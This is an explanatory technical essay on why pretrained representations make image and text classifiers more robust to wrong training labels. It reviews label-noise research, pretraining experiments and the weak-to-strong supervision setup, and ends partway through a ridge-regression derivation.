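# Why pretrained representations make models more robust to noisy training labels

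## Wrong labels, pretraining and weak supervision: the background

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, for instance photographs into cats, dogs and trucks. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from examples labeled with their class. Some of those labels are wrong. Researchers call wrong labels in training data *label noise*, and the share of labels that are wrong is the *noise rate*. A network trained on noisy labels is usually less accurate than one trained on clean labels. Networks that have had *pretraining*, which is training on a large general dataset before the target task, usually lose less accuracy than networks that start from random weights. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Averaged over a range of noise levels,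 the error was 28.7% without pretraining and 15.9% with it.

Researchers have offered several explanations for this robustness, and since 2023 the question has also interested those who study weak supervision. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on labels produced by weaker models. The weaker models' mistakes made some of these labels wrong, but the strong models still mostly outperformed the weaker ones.

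### Where wrong labels come from

Good labels are expensive. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), describes two common ways to save money, which are to pay non-experts on a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or to take an image's label from the text around it on a web page. Experts also make mistakes when the material is hard, and an attacker can flip labels on purpose. The survey reports noise rates from 8.0% to 38.5% in real datasets. Test sets also contain wrong labels, though at a lower rate. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten test sets.

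*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measured human labeling error by paying Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, three workers to an image, and comparing their answers with the official labels. All three workers agreed on about 60% of the images. A single worker's labels were wrong roughly 18% of the time. Taking a majority vote lowered the error rate to 9%, while choosing a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one raised it to 40%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, labels from a single worker per image were also wrong about 40% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable. For example, when a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label tends to be "flatfish", but workers tended to label it "man".

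Trucks and automobiles were mislabeled as each other in roughly 25% to 30% of cases, much more often than other classes were confused. Mislabeled animals were mostly labeled as other animals.

### Kinds of noise

A *noise transition matrix* is the standard way to write such patterns down. For K classes it has K rows and K columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j:

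Tᵢⱼ = P(label is j, given that the true class is i)

Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probability of a correct label.

Under *symmetric* noise, errors are spread evenly over the other classes. If the noise rate is τ, every diagonal entry of the matrix is 1 − τ and every other entry is τ/(K − 1). Under *asymmetric* noise, some wrong labels are more likely than others. For example, a dog may be mislabelled "cat" more often than "fish". In the extreme case, which Song and colleagues call pair noise, all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. In both types, the label probabilities depend only on the true class, so a sharp picture of a truck and a blurred one are equally likely to be mislabelled. Under *instance-dependent* noise, the matrix also varies with the input x.

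Human labeling errors are instance-dependent, at least on these images. Wei and colleagues grouped the images in each true class into five clusters by visual similarity and estimated a separate row of the matrix for each cluster. The rows differed between clusters, and in a statistical test against artificial noise with the same average matrix, the differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (p about 10⁻³⁶). An ordinary network trained on the noisiest set of human labels reached 77.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, nine points lower than the same network trained on artificial labels with the same average matrix. The gap was only about one point on CIFAR-100, so the nine-point gap shouldn't be treated as typical.

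The same nominal noise rate can also mean different things in different papers. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) describes two conventions for symmetric noise. In the first, a corrupted label always moves to a different class. In the second, the replacement is drawn from all the classes, including the correct one, so some "corrupted" labels are still correct. With ten classes and a nominal strength of 60%, the first convention leaves 40% of labels correct and the second leaves 46%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the first convention in words, but their matrix formula follows the second, so with ten classes a strength of 60% in that formula gives a noise rate of 54%.

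### Why the right answer can survive

Suppose a dataset has ten classes, and 60% of the labels in each class are changed, split evenly among the other nine. Most labels are now wrong, but 40% of the cat pictures are still labeled "cat", while each of the nine wrong labels appears on 60/9, or about 6.7%, of them. "Cat" is six times as common as any other label, so the most common label in a large enough sample of cat pictures would be correct.

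If the errors, still 60% of the labels, all go to one class, say "dog", then 60% of the cats are labeled "dog" and 40% are labeled "cat", so the most common label is wrong. More data with the same pattern of errors only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

| How the errors fall (ten classes) | Noise rate | Right label | Commonest wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the other nine | 60% | 40% | 6.7% |
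| Evenly over the other nine | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| All to one class | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| All to one class | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Under symmetric noise, the correct label remains the most common one as long as 1 − τ > τ/(K − 1), which is equivalent to τ < (K − 1)/K. For ten classes, this limit is 90%. When all errors go to one class, the limit is 50% regardless of the number of classes.

Real inputs can be ambiguous even before anyone mislabels them, and Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, extend the argument to that case. Write pₖ(x) for the probability that input x truly belongs to class k, and qₖ(x) for the probability that it carries the label k. Under symmetric noise

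qₖ(x) = τ/(K − 1) + [1 − τ − τ/(K − 1)] · pₖ(x)

The factor in square brackets is positive whenever τ is below (K − 1)/K, so the class with the largest p also has the largest q. Suppose a blurred picture is a cat with probability 70% and a dog with probability 30%. At 60% symmetric noise, the label is "cat" with probability 30%, "dog" with probability 16.7%, and each of the other eight classes with probability 6.7%. The cat is still the more likely label, but its lead over the dog has shrunk from 40 points to about 13. A method whose estimates of the label probabilities become exact as the data grow will therefore eventually make the same choices as it would have made with clean labels. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had earlier derived the same limit on τ by a different argument, for loss functions whose values sum to a constant over all classes.

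The shrinking lead also explains why training on noisy labels takes more data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled examples and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every clean one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, only 11 labels in 101 are correct, compared with 10.1 by pure chance. A small convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy. But to reach 90%, it needed about 2,000 clean examples when there were ten random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Errors that favoured particular wrong classes did little extra harm until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. The test is lenient because adding wrong labels leaves the correct ones in place, whereas in a dataset of fixed size every extra error also removes a correct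 label. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones.

In real noisy data, a wrong label is sometimes more common than the right one. When Wei and colleagues had CIFAR-100 images relabelled, workers gave pine trees, shrews and streetcars one particular wrong label more often than the right one. Instance-dependent noise can also do this to some of the images in a class without it showing in the average matrix. Suppose that 40% of trucks are labelled "automobile", and that all of these errors fall on the blurrier half of the pictures. The right label is still the more common one across the whole class, but 80% of the blurry half is labelled "automobile". Training therefore pushes a network that can tell blurred pictures from sharp ones to call blurred trucks automobiles.

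### Memorisation

The discussion so far concerns what a sufficiently good method could recover from the labels. A network may instead fit the wrong label of each individual training example rather than the general pattern, which is called *memorisation*. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), is the classic demonstration. Many later authors cite it by its 2017 conference date.

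"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" (Zhang et al., 2017) describes training ordinary image networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every training label with a random one, with no change to the training settings. The labels had no relation to the pictures' content, but an Inception network with about 1.6 million adjustable weights still reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training images. It scored 9.8% on the test set, which is chance for ten classes, compared with about 86% when trained on the true labels. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

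When only some of the labels were random, the networks again fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. The networks had learned the remaining signal and memorized the wrong labels. Common regularization methods (weight decay, dropout and data augmentation) did not reliably prevent this, though AlexNet failed to fit random labels when trained with weight decay. Song and colleagues show similar results on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, where a network trained with all the common regularization methods still performs much worse than one trained on clean labels.

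As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reconstructs the random-label argument, a family of networks that could express only simple rules would have had high training error on random labels, and the networks tested did not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes only that a network's architecture cannot by itself explain why it generalises when it does. The explanation must also include other factors, such as the structure of the data and the bias of the training procedure.

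The initial weights plausibly belong on that list too. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that pretraining on random labels sometimes helped a network on new images with real labels, but hurt it under other conditions.

### Pretraining, probes and fine-tuning

Forms of pretraining differ in what the network predicts. In *supervised* pretraining, it learns to classify a large labelled dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images. *Self-supervised* pretraining needs no human labels because the training task is built from the inputs themselves. The contrastive version takes two altered copies of one image, such as two crops with different colouring, and trains the network to give them similar internal vectors while keeping the vectors of different images apart. DINO, another self-supervised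 method, also matches altered copies of an image but does not push different images apart. In *language-model* pretraining, which is also self-supervised, the model predicts the next word or word fragment over a very large body of text.

Pretraining of any form produces a network that turns an input x into a *representation*, the vector of internal activations it computes for x. Two common ways to use this network on a new task are linear probing and fine-tuning. A *linear probe* freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on top. If φ(x) is the representation, the probe computes a score wₖ · φ(x) + bₖ for each class k, with learned wₖ and bₖ, and picks the class with the highest score. *Fine-tuning* also trains the network's own weights, so φ changes along with the classifier.

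Fine-tuning is more powerful than linear probing. On a selection of language tasks with correct labels, Burns and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 72% for linear probes and 82% for fine-tuning, so the frozen representations did not hold the answers in a fully linear form. But the extra freedom of fine-tuning also makes it easier to fit wrong labels. If two pictures of cats have nearly the same vector, a probe with moderate weights will give them nearly the same scores, whatever their labels. Fine-tuning can move the two vectors apart until the model fits each picture's label, even if one label is wrong.

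### The weak-to-strong experiment

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To study this problem, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI set up an analogous experiment in which a small model takes the human's place. The experiment has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, then have it label examples it has not seen. This is the *weak supervisor*. For the language tasks, 22 datasets recast as two-way classification, the supervisor trained on one half of each dataset and labelled the other half.
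2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those labels. This is the *strong student*.
3. Fine-tune the same larger model on correct labels. This is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the student could have done with good supervision.

The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

It is 0 when the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 when the student does as well as it would have with correct labels.

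One of their experiments used images and linear probes instead of text and fine-tuning. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that scored 56.6% on ImageNet. The student was a linear probe on the representations of a DINO network, which was pretrained without class labels. The probe reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct ones, so the PGR is (60.7 − 56.6)/(63.7 − 56.6), or about 58%. With a larger DINO network, the probe reached 64.2% on AlexNet's labels against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. The larger student was more accurate but had a lower PGR because its ceiling rose more, so a PGR means little without the accuracies used to calculate it. Results also vary a lot by task. The largest students often recovered more than half the gap on the language datasets, but students usually recovered only around 10% when predicting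 which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer.

AlexNet's labels have a noise rate of about 43%. That would be mild if the errors were spread symmetrically over a thousand classes, where the limit is 99.9%. But AlexNet's errors fall on pictures that are hard for it to classify, and Burns and colleagues class the errors of weak supervisors as instance-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. The difference is clearest with unlimited data. Symmetric errors then average out, and by the argument of Priebe and colleagues the student could reach its ceiling. With unlimited labels from a weak model, Burns and colleagues expect a student that simply fits them to imitate its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, for a PGR of zero. Where students do better than that, something must be leading them towards the correct answer before the imitation is complete.

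Burns and colleagues offer *salience* as an intuitive explanation. They suggest that gains are possible when the strong model's representations already make the correct concept easier to extract than other concepts that would fit the same labels. Researchers on noisy labels had already spent years studying why pretrained networks resist wrong labels, and the question is whether their explanations anticipated salience.

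## How much robustness pretraining adds

Any explanation of why pretrained networks resist wrong labels has to account for the size of the effect. In 2018 it was unclear whether pretraining improved fully trained models at all. Most object detectors started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, but He, Girshick and Dollár argued in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) that this mainly saved training time.

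### Faster training or better models

Kaiming He and colleagues trained object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a photograph and name them. They used COCO, a dataset with about 118,000 training images, and started some detectors from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. The score was average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when boxes are well placed and correctly named. On a common training schedule, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 and the one started from random weights scored 36.8. When both trained for three times as long, the pretrained detector scored 41.1 and the other 41.3.

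With only 10,000 training images, the scores were still nearly equal, at 25.9 from scratch and 26.0 with pretraining, although the detector trained from scratch needed 220,000 steps instead of 60,000. Pretraining helped more with fewer images, raising the score from 9.3 to 16.0 with 3,500 images and from 3.5 to 9.9 with 1,000. He and colleagues also saw a pretrained detector overfit on 35,000 images until they retuned its settings. They concluded that pretraining doesn't necessarily reduce overfitting unless data are very scarce, and warned that short training schedules make training from scratch look worse than it is.

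Experiments with no added label errors showed that a network without pretraining can catch up with a pretrained one by training for longer. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted this result for clean data but denied that it carried over to noisy labels, because longer training also gives the network time to memorise the errors. When they corrupted 60% of the labels, a network trained from scratch eventually got worse on the test set as training continued.

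The two findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. Pretraining helped the detectors when they had few correct labels, and noise reduces the number of correct labels. A training set of 50,000 images at 80% noise has only 10,000 correct labels, and Rolnick and colleagues found that a network needs more correct examples when they are mixed with wrong ones. Some of the robustness that pretraining adds may therefore be its long-known benefit when training data is limited.

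### The label-corruption tests

Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted the labels of the CIFAR training images at 11 strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each strength they trained Wide Residual Networks, a common type of image classifier, both from random weights and from weights pretrained on the shrunken ImageNet images. They plotted test error against corruption strength, joined the points with straight lines and took the area under the curve. This area is roughly the average error over all strengths, in per cent, so lower is better.

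| Dataset and starting weights | No correction | Forward Correction | Gold Loss Correction, 5% trusted labels | Gold Loss Correction, 10% trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 28.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 15.9 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 55.4 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 39.1 | 42.8 | 33.7 | 28.4 |

Without any correction for noise, pretraining cut the area by 45% on CIFAR-10 and by 29% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure understates the effect a little because it includes noise at strength 1, where the paper's formula makes labels completely random. A method with no other source of labels can only guess there, so its error on ten classes is 90%, which adds 4.5 to the area with or without pretraining. Excluding that 4.5, pretraining reduced the area from 24.2 to 11.4, or by slightly more than half.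 The area also counts errors made after training on clean labels, so it can't distinguish a network that resists noise from one that is simply better at the task.

The other columns of the table show results for pretraining combined with methods designed for noisy labels. Forward Correction estimates the noise transition matrix from the noisy data, then uses the estimate to train a classifier that predicts the clean labels. Gold Loss Correction (GLC) also estimates the matrix, but uses a small trusted set of examples whose labels are known to be correct. Pretraining helped GLC more than doubling the trusted set did. A pretrained network with 5% trusted labels had an area of 7.2 on CIFAR-10, compared with 11.5 for a network trained from scratch with 10%, and it also did better on CIFAR-100.

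Forward Correction helped the networks trained from scratch on both datasets. On pretrained networks, it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and did worse than no correction on CIFAR-100, at 42.8 against 39.1. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that researchers who test only on networks without pretraining may develop methods that work poorly on pretrained ones. But the pretrained runs also used different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The rate was 0.001 without correction and 0.01 with it, because the correction made training more erratic. The higher rate moves the weights further from their pretrained values, which might account for some of the 3.7-point difference on CIFAR-100.

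### What the network had already seen

Removing the classes related to CIFAR-10 from ImageNet did not make the pretrained network less robust. ImageNet has many classes of dogs, cats, birds and trucks, so the network's robustness might have come just from seeing extra correctly labelled pictures of the things in CIFAR-10. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes and pretrained again. The area under the error curve was 14.5, slightly better than the 15.9 with all the classes.

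So the gain on CIFAR-10 doesn't depend on having seen clean labels for its own classes. Clean labels could still help indirectly, since 847 classes of correctly labelled photographs remained, and learning to tell those apart may produce features that also separate cats from trucks. There is no obvious reason why removing relevant data should help, so the improvement from 15.9 to 14.5 is probably chance variation between runs. Differences of about a point elsewhere in these results may also be chance.

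The content of the pretraining data mattered more on CIFAR-100, which has finer classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, the area on CIFAR-10 was 19.3, which keeps about three quarters of the gain from ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it was 49.5, which keeps only about a third. Changing the architecture also affected the CIFAR-100 gain more. With the All Convolutional Network, ImageNet pretraining reduced the area from 23.7 to 14.8 on CIFAR-10, but only from 46.5 to 41.0 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 gain is therefore fairly stable, while the 16-point gain on CIFAR-100 is at the high end of what they found.

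### Ten epochs against a hundred

A more serious weakness is that the networks being compared were trained differently. The pretrained networks without noise correction trained for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) at a learning rate of 0.001. The networks without pretraining trained for 100 epochs at a rate of 0.1 and used dropout, which the pretrained networks did not. If long training lets a network memorise wrong labels, the networks trained from scratch had far more time to do so, and some of the 12.8-point gain on CIFAR-10 may come from the pretrained networks' shorter training. The main results don't include a network trained from scratch and stopped at its best epoch.

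The COCO experiments found that a network with random weights needs longer to learn, so a fairer test than giving both networks 10 epochs is to train both for a long time and compare the best accuracy each reaches. Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) ran such a test in *Pre-Train To Gain*, using CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise. Both networks trained on the noisy labels for 100 epochs, one of them after 25 epochs of pretraining on the same images without labels. The pretrained network peaked sooner, reached a higher accuracy and then declined more slowly than the network trained from scratch, whose accuracy fell sharply after its peak.

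Early stopping therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, at least for that dataset and noise rate. The slower decline also helps in practice, because picking the best epoch usually requires some clean labels, and someone with only noisy labels can easily stop at the wrong time.

### Pretraining without labels

Self-supervised pretraining on the task's own images is a cleaner test of whether good features are enough, because it uses none of the million-plus outside images and labels that ImageNet pretraining adds. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, pretrained a network on the CIFAR images with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. They then fine-tuned all its weights on noisy labels for the same images, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Fine-tuning lasted 120 epochs, so a short schedule can't explain their results either.

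| Nominal noise | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.1 | 94.6 | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| 20% | 86.8 | 93.3 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
| 50% | 79.4 | 92.0 | 46.7 | 67.9 |
| 80% | 62.9 | 88.8 | 19.9 | 59.8 |
| 90% | 42.7 | 82.9 | 10.1 | 52.1 |

The numbers are test accuracies in per cent. With clean labels, pretraining made almost no difference, as He and colleagues would have predicted. At 90% noise, the pretrained network was about 40 percentage points more accurate on both datasets. A nominal noise rate of 90% on ten classes makes 81% of labels wrong, because some replaced labels are correct by chance.

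Ghosh and Lan took the from-scratch figures from earlier work that used a different, smaller network, so the comparison isn't exact. But the two networks were within a point of each other on clean labels, so the difference in architecture seems unlikely to explain a 40-point gap under noise. They concluded that accuracy drops under noise because the network lacks good visual representations. On this view, wrong labels do much of their damage by keeping a network from learning useful features, and a network that already has those features avoids that damage.

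Pretraining alone was not the best remedy at every noise rate. DivideMix, a method that treats suspicious examples as if they had no label, scored 93.2% on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise without pretraining, compared with 88.8% for the pretrained network. At 90% noise DivideMix fell to 76%. (The text of the paper gives it 93.2% at 90% noise as well, but this looks like the 80% figure copied by mistake, since the gain that Ghosh and Lan claim over it only fits 76%.)

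In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) trained a small network with three robust methods, each with and without SimCLR pretraining. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. ELR pulls the network's predictions towards the ones it made earlier in training. Crust tries to select examples with correct labels and trains on those. These are the gains in accuracy from pretraining, in percentage points, averaged over the three methods:

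| Symmetric noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 28.8 | 14.7 |

The averages at 80% differ slightly from the 27.2 and 15.6 in the paper's abstract, but pretraining still adds almost nothing at low noise and a great deal at high noise. The gains also vary widely between methods. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, pretraining added 44 points to Crust and 34 to Mixup, but only 8 to ELR, which was already by far the best of the three without pretraining.

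The gains at 20% and 50% noise are much smaller than those of Ghosh and Lan, probably because the robust methods had already undone most of the harm from the noisy labels. Xue and colleagues' accuracy tables don't include a network trained from scratch with ordinary training, so these gains measure what pretraining adds to a robust method, which is a harder test. When they fine-tuned the pretrained network without any robust method, it reached 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, higher than every method they tested without pretraining, but at 20% noise several of those methods beat it.

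At 80% noise, with pretraining and Mixup, a network with 46 times as many parameters reached 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.8% for the small network, and 69.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 30.3%. These results don't establish that larger networks gain more robustness from pretraining. Some of the improvement could be due to size alone, because there is no result for the large network without pretraining.

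### Outside images or the task's own images

Szczecina and colleagues compared SimCLR on CIFAR-10's own images with ImageNet pretraining. Every network then trained for 10 epochs on noisy labels.

| Symmetric noise | From scratch | ImageNet | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| 60% | 59.5 | 74.0 | 77.5 |
| 80% | 27.3 | 33.7 | 57.2 |

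The 83.3% for training from scratch on clean labels is low, since similar networks reach about 95% with longer training. SimCLR's 5.4-point lead on clean labels is therefore probably the head start that He and colleagues described, which would shrink with longer training. The gain in robustness is the growth in the lead beyond those 5.4 points, which was less than a point at 20% noise, 4.4 points at 40%, 12.6 at 60% and 24.5 at 80%.

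In experiments by Szczecina and colleagues, ImageNet pretraining beat training from scratch by 14.5 points at 60% noise and by 6.4 points at 80%, where the lead was smaller than the variation between ImageNet runs. They write that ImageNet pretraining offers "little to no advantage" as noise increases, but their results support this only at 80%. Ghosh and Lan found a clear advantage even at that nominal noise level. ImageNet pretraining gave 83.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 20 points above training from scratch and about five below SimCLR.

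Whether pretraining works better on outside images or on the task's own images depends on how closely the outside images match the task and how many images the task has. Clothing1M contains a million pictures from online shops, with labels taken from the surrounding text, and about 38% of those labels are wrong. Only two of its 14 classes appear in ImageNet. Ghosh and Lan reached 73.3% accuracy by pretraining on the clothing images with SimCLR, compared with 68.9% for ImageNet weights in earlier work. Szczecina and colleagues also found that pretraining on the clothing images beat ImageNet. But ImageNet pretraining did much better than pretraining on the task's own images in a segmentation task, where the network assigns every pixel to a class, with only about 1,500 training images. Combining the two in sequence worked best there.

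The way a pretrained network is used afterwards also matters. Szczecina and colleagues trained classifiers on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, some of them starting from the published weights of DINOv2, a successor to DINO. Between clean labels and 40% noise, a linear probe on DINOv2's frozen features lost 1.9 points of accuracy and a fine-tuned DINOv2 lost 3.8, while a network trained from scratch lost 6.8. Fine-tuning began from a higher accuracy, so it still finished slightly ahead of the probe. (According to the paper, this fine-tuning used the test set. That is presumably a slip in the wording, but if it isn't, the accuracies are too high.)

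### Human errors and systematic errors

Most of these experiments spread the errors evenly over the wrong classes, but pretraining helps less when the errors come from people. Szczecina and colleagues also used the CIFAR labels that Wei and colleagues collected from Mechanical Turk workers, which let them compare human errors with artificial ones on the same images.

| Labels | CIFAR-10, gain from SimCLR | CIFAR-100, gain from SimCLR |
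|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| About 40% human errors | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 40% symmetric noise | 9.8 | 9.0 |

With human errors, pretraining added about half a point more than it did with clean labels. This suggests that nearly all of its benefit was the head start it also gives with clean labels, and very little was robustness to wrong labels. On a cleaner set of human labels, with about 10% errors, the gain was 4.4 points. Networks trained from scratch did about as well with human errors as with artificial ones at the same rate (72.7% and 73.0% on CIFAR-10), so the human errors were about as harmful, but pretraining repaired less of the harm.

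This comparison is imperfect because pretraining lasted 50 epochs for the human labels and 100 for the others, although Szczecina and colleagues found that the benefit levels off after about 50. The results also varied by up to two points between runs, which is large relative to a gain of 3.7. Still, the gap between human and artificial errors on CIFAR-100 is over five points. This gap also matters for weak supervision, because a weak model's errors, like human errors, depend on the individual example.

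Pretraining has more room to improve accuracy when the label errors are real ones from web data. Xue and colleagues trained on 66,000 images from WebVision, a dataset gathered from image searches, in which the share of wrong labels varies widely between classes. SimCLR pretraining raised accuracy by 5.0 points with Mixup and by 3.3 points with ELR. They give no result for clean labels in this experiment, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from robustness.

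Artificial errors that always replace a label with that of a similar class fall in between. Ghosh and Lan relabelled some trucks as automobiles and some deer as horses, for example, and did the same with neighbouring classes in CIFAR-100. At 40% noise on CIFAR-100, the pretrained network scored 54.3% and a network trained from scratch scored 42.7%. The pretrained network's accuracy was 21 points lower than with clean labels, whereas symmetric noise at a nominal rate of 50% had lowered it by less than eight points.

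### Tables of data

Images may suit contrastive pretraining particularly well, because cropping or recolouring a photograph rarely changes what is in it. In *SCARF*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) applied contrastive pretraining to tables of data. To make an altered copy of a row, they pick 60% of the columns at random and replace each value with one from the same column in another row. The network learns to match each row with its altered copy. They tested this on 69 public classification datasets and repeated every run 30 times.

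With clean labels, pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 2.35% relative to the same network without it. With 30% of labels replaced at random, the gain was 2.26%, so it did not grow with noise. When Bahri and colleagues added pretraining to other techniques, the gain did grow somewhat with noise, for instance from 1.7% to 2.7% with Mixup. These averages leave out datasets where the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so they overstate the typical gain.

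Two features of the experiment may explain why noise made so little difference. First, a replacement label could happen to be the correct one, so the true noise rate on a dataset with two classes was only 15%, and pretraining's gains on images were also small at low noise. Second, training ended once a network's accuracy on clean validation labels stopped improving. This prevents the worst memorisation of wrong labels in networks without pretraining, which removes one of the main ways pretraining could have helped.

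### Text

In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) studied BERT, an early language model that learned to fill in missing words. They randomly changed up to half of the labels in news text, then fine-tuned BERT on it to find names of people, places and organisations. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of all the names that it finds.

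BERT learned in three phases. At first, its scores on the training data and on new text rose together. Both then levelled off for several epochs, during which BERT gave the mislabelled words their correct labels. Finally, it began to memorise the wrong labels, and its scores on new text dropped. With 30% noise, its score on new text during the plateau was only 0.9% below its score with clean labels.

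A long plateau makes early stopping much easier, because any epoch within it will do. It also makes the errors easy to find. After four epochs of fine-tuning, Tänzer and colleagues sorted the training examples into two groups by how well BERT's predictions fitted their labels. The worse-fitting group matched the mislabelled examples with an F1 between 94% and 98%, depending on the noise rate.

The same architecture with random weights had no plateau. It did worse overall and fitted more of the wrong labels with each epoch. Only the starting weights differed, so this is good evidence that pretraining produced the plateau. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later models of the same family, also had one. But when Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned an image network pretrained on ImageNet, using the same settings as for BERT, the network had no plateau and started memorising wrong CIFAR-10 labels straight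 away.

The same robustness made it harder for BERT to learn rare classes. Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the sentences containing place names from the training data and kept the labels correct. BERT needed about 25 such sentences to predict the place-name class at all, and about 100 to predict it well. A model that ignores labels that don't fit the general pattern will also ignore a rare class until it has seen enough examples of it.

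Human errors weaken the effect in text as they do in images. *NoiseBench* (2024) reports similar experiments on finding names in text, with both real and simulated annotation errors. With simulated errors, the models agreed better with the clean labels than with the noisy ones during the early epochs, but with real errors they fitted the wrong labels from the start.

Memorising wrong labels does not always make a model less accurate. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on tasks such as addition, with some of the answers wrong. The models first gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabelled examples. They then learned the wrong answers, but were still almost perfect on new sums. Addition follows an exact rule, and a model can keep the rule while storing exceptions. A model is less certain about new cases when it names things in photographs or news text, so the wrong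 labels it has memorised may affect its predictions there.

Label noise still harms larger language models. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that Li and Sen compared three kinds of noise in fine-tuning data, on three families of language models and three tasks, and found that wrong labels did more damage than bad grammar or typing errors. The same paper describes SiDyP, which corrects noisy labels by looking at the labels of similar examples and improved a BERT classifier by about 7 points on average. A gain of that size suggests that a good part of the harm from wrong labels remained despite pretraining.

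## Why a classifier on pretrained features averages out random errors

Pretraining helps most when label errors are frequent and random, and much less when they come from human annotators. The geometry of pretrained features may explain both findings. A linear probe must give similar scores to similar representations, so if all pictures of cats have nearly the same representation, the probe fits an average of their labels. When the errors are random, "cat" still has the largest weight in that average.

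### What the probe keeps

The mathematics is simplest for *ridge regression*, which fits scores to labels by least squares and penalises large weights. Put the representations of n training examples into a matrix F, one row per example. For each class, write the labels as a list y of n numbers, with 1 for every example that carries that label and 0 for the others. The probe chooses the weights w that minimise

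‖y − Fw‖² + β‖w‖²

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, splits F into separate directions. Each direction i has a pattern uᵢ, which is a list of n numbers, one per example, and a singular value sᵢ, which measures how strongly the representations vary along that pattern. The patterns are at right angles to each other, so the minimisation splits into one small problem per direction. Let aᵢ be the component of the labels along pattern i, and cᵢ the component of the probe's scores. To produce cᵢ the probe needs a weight of cᵢ/sᵢ, so it minimises

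(aᵢ − cᵢ)² + β · cᵢ²/sᵢ²

Setting the derivative with respect to cᵢ to zero gives

cᵢ = aᵢ · sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + β)

The probe keeps nearly all of the labels' component along a direction when sᵢ² is much larger than β, half when they are equal, and almost none when sᵢ² is much smaller.

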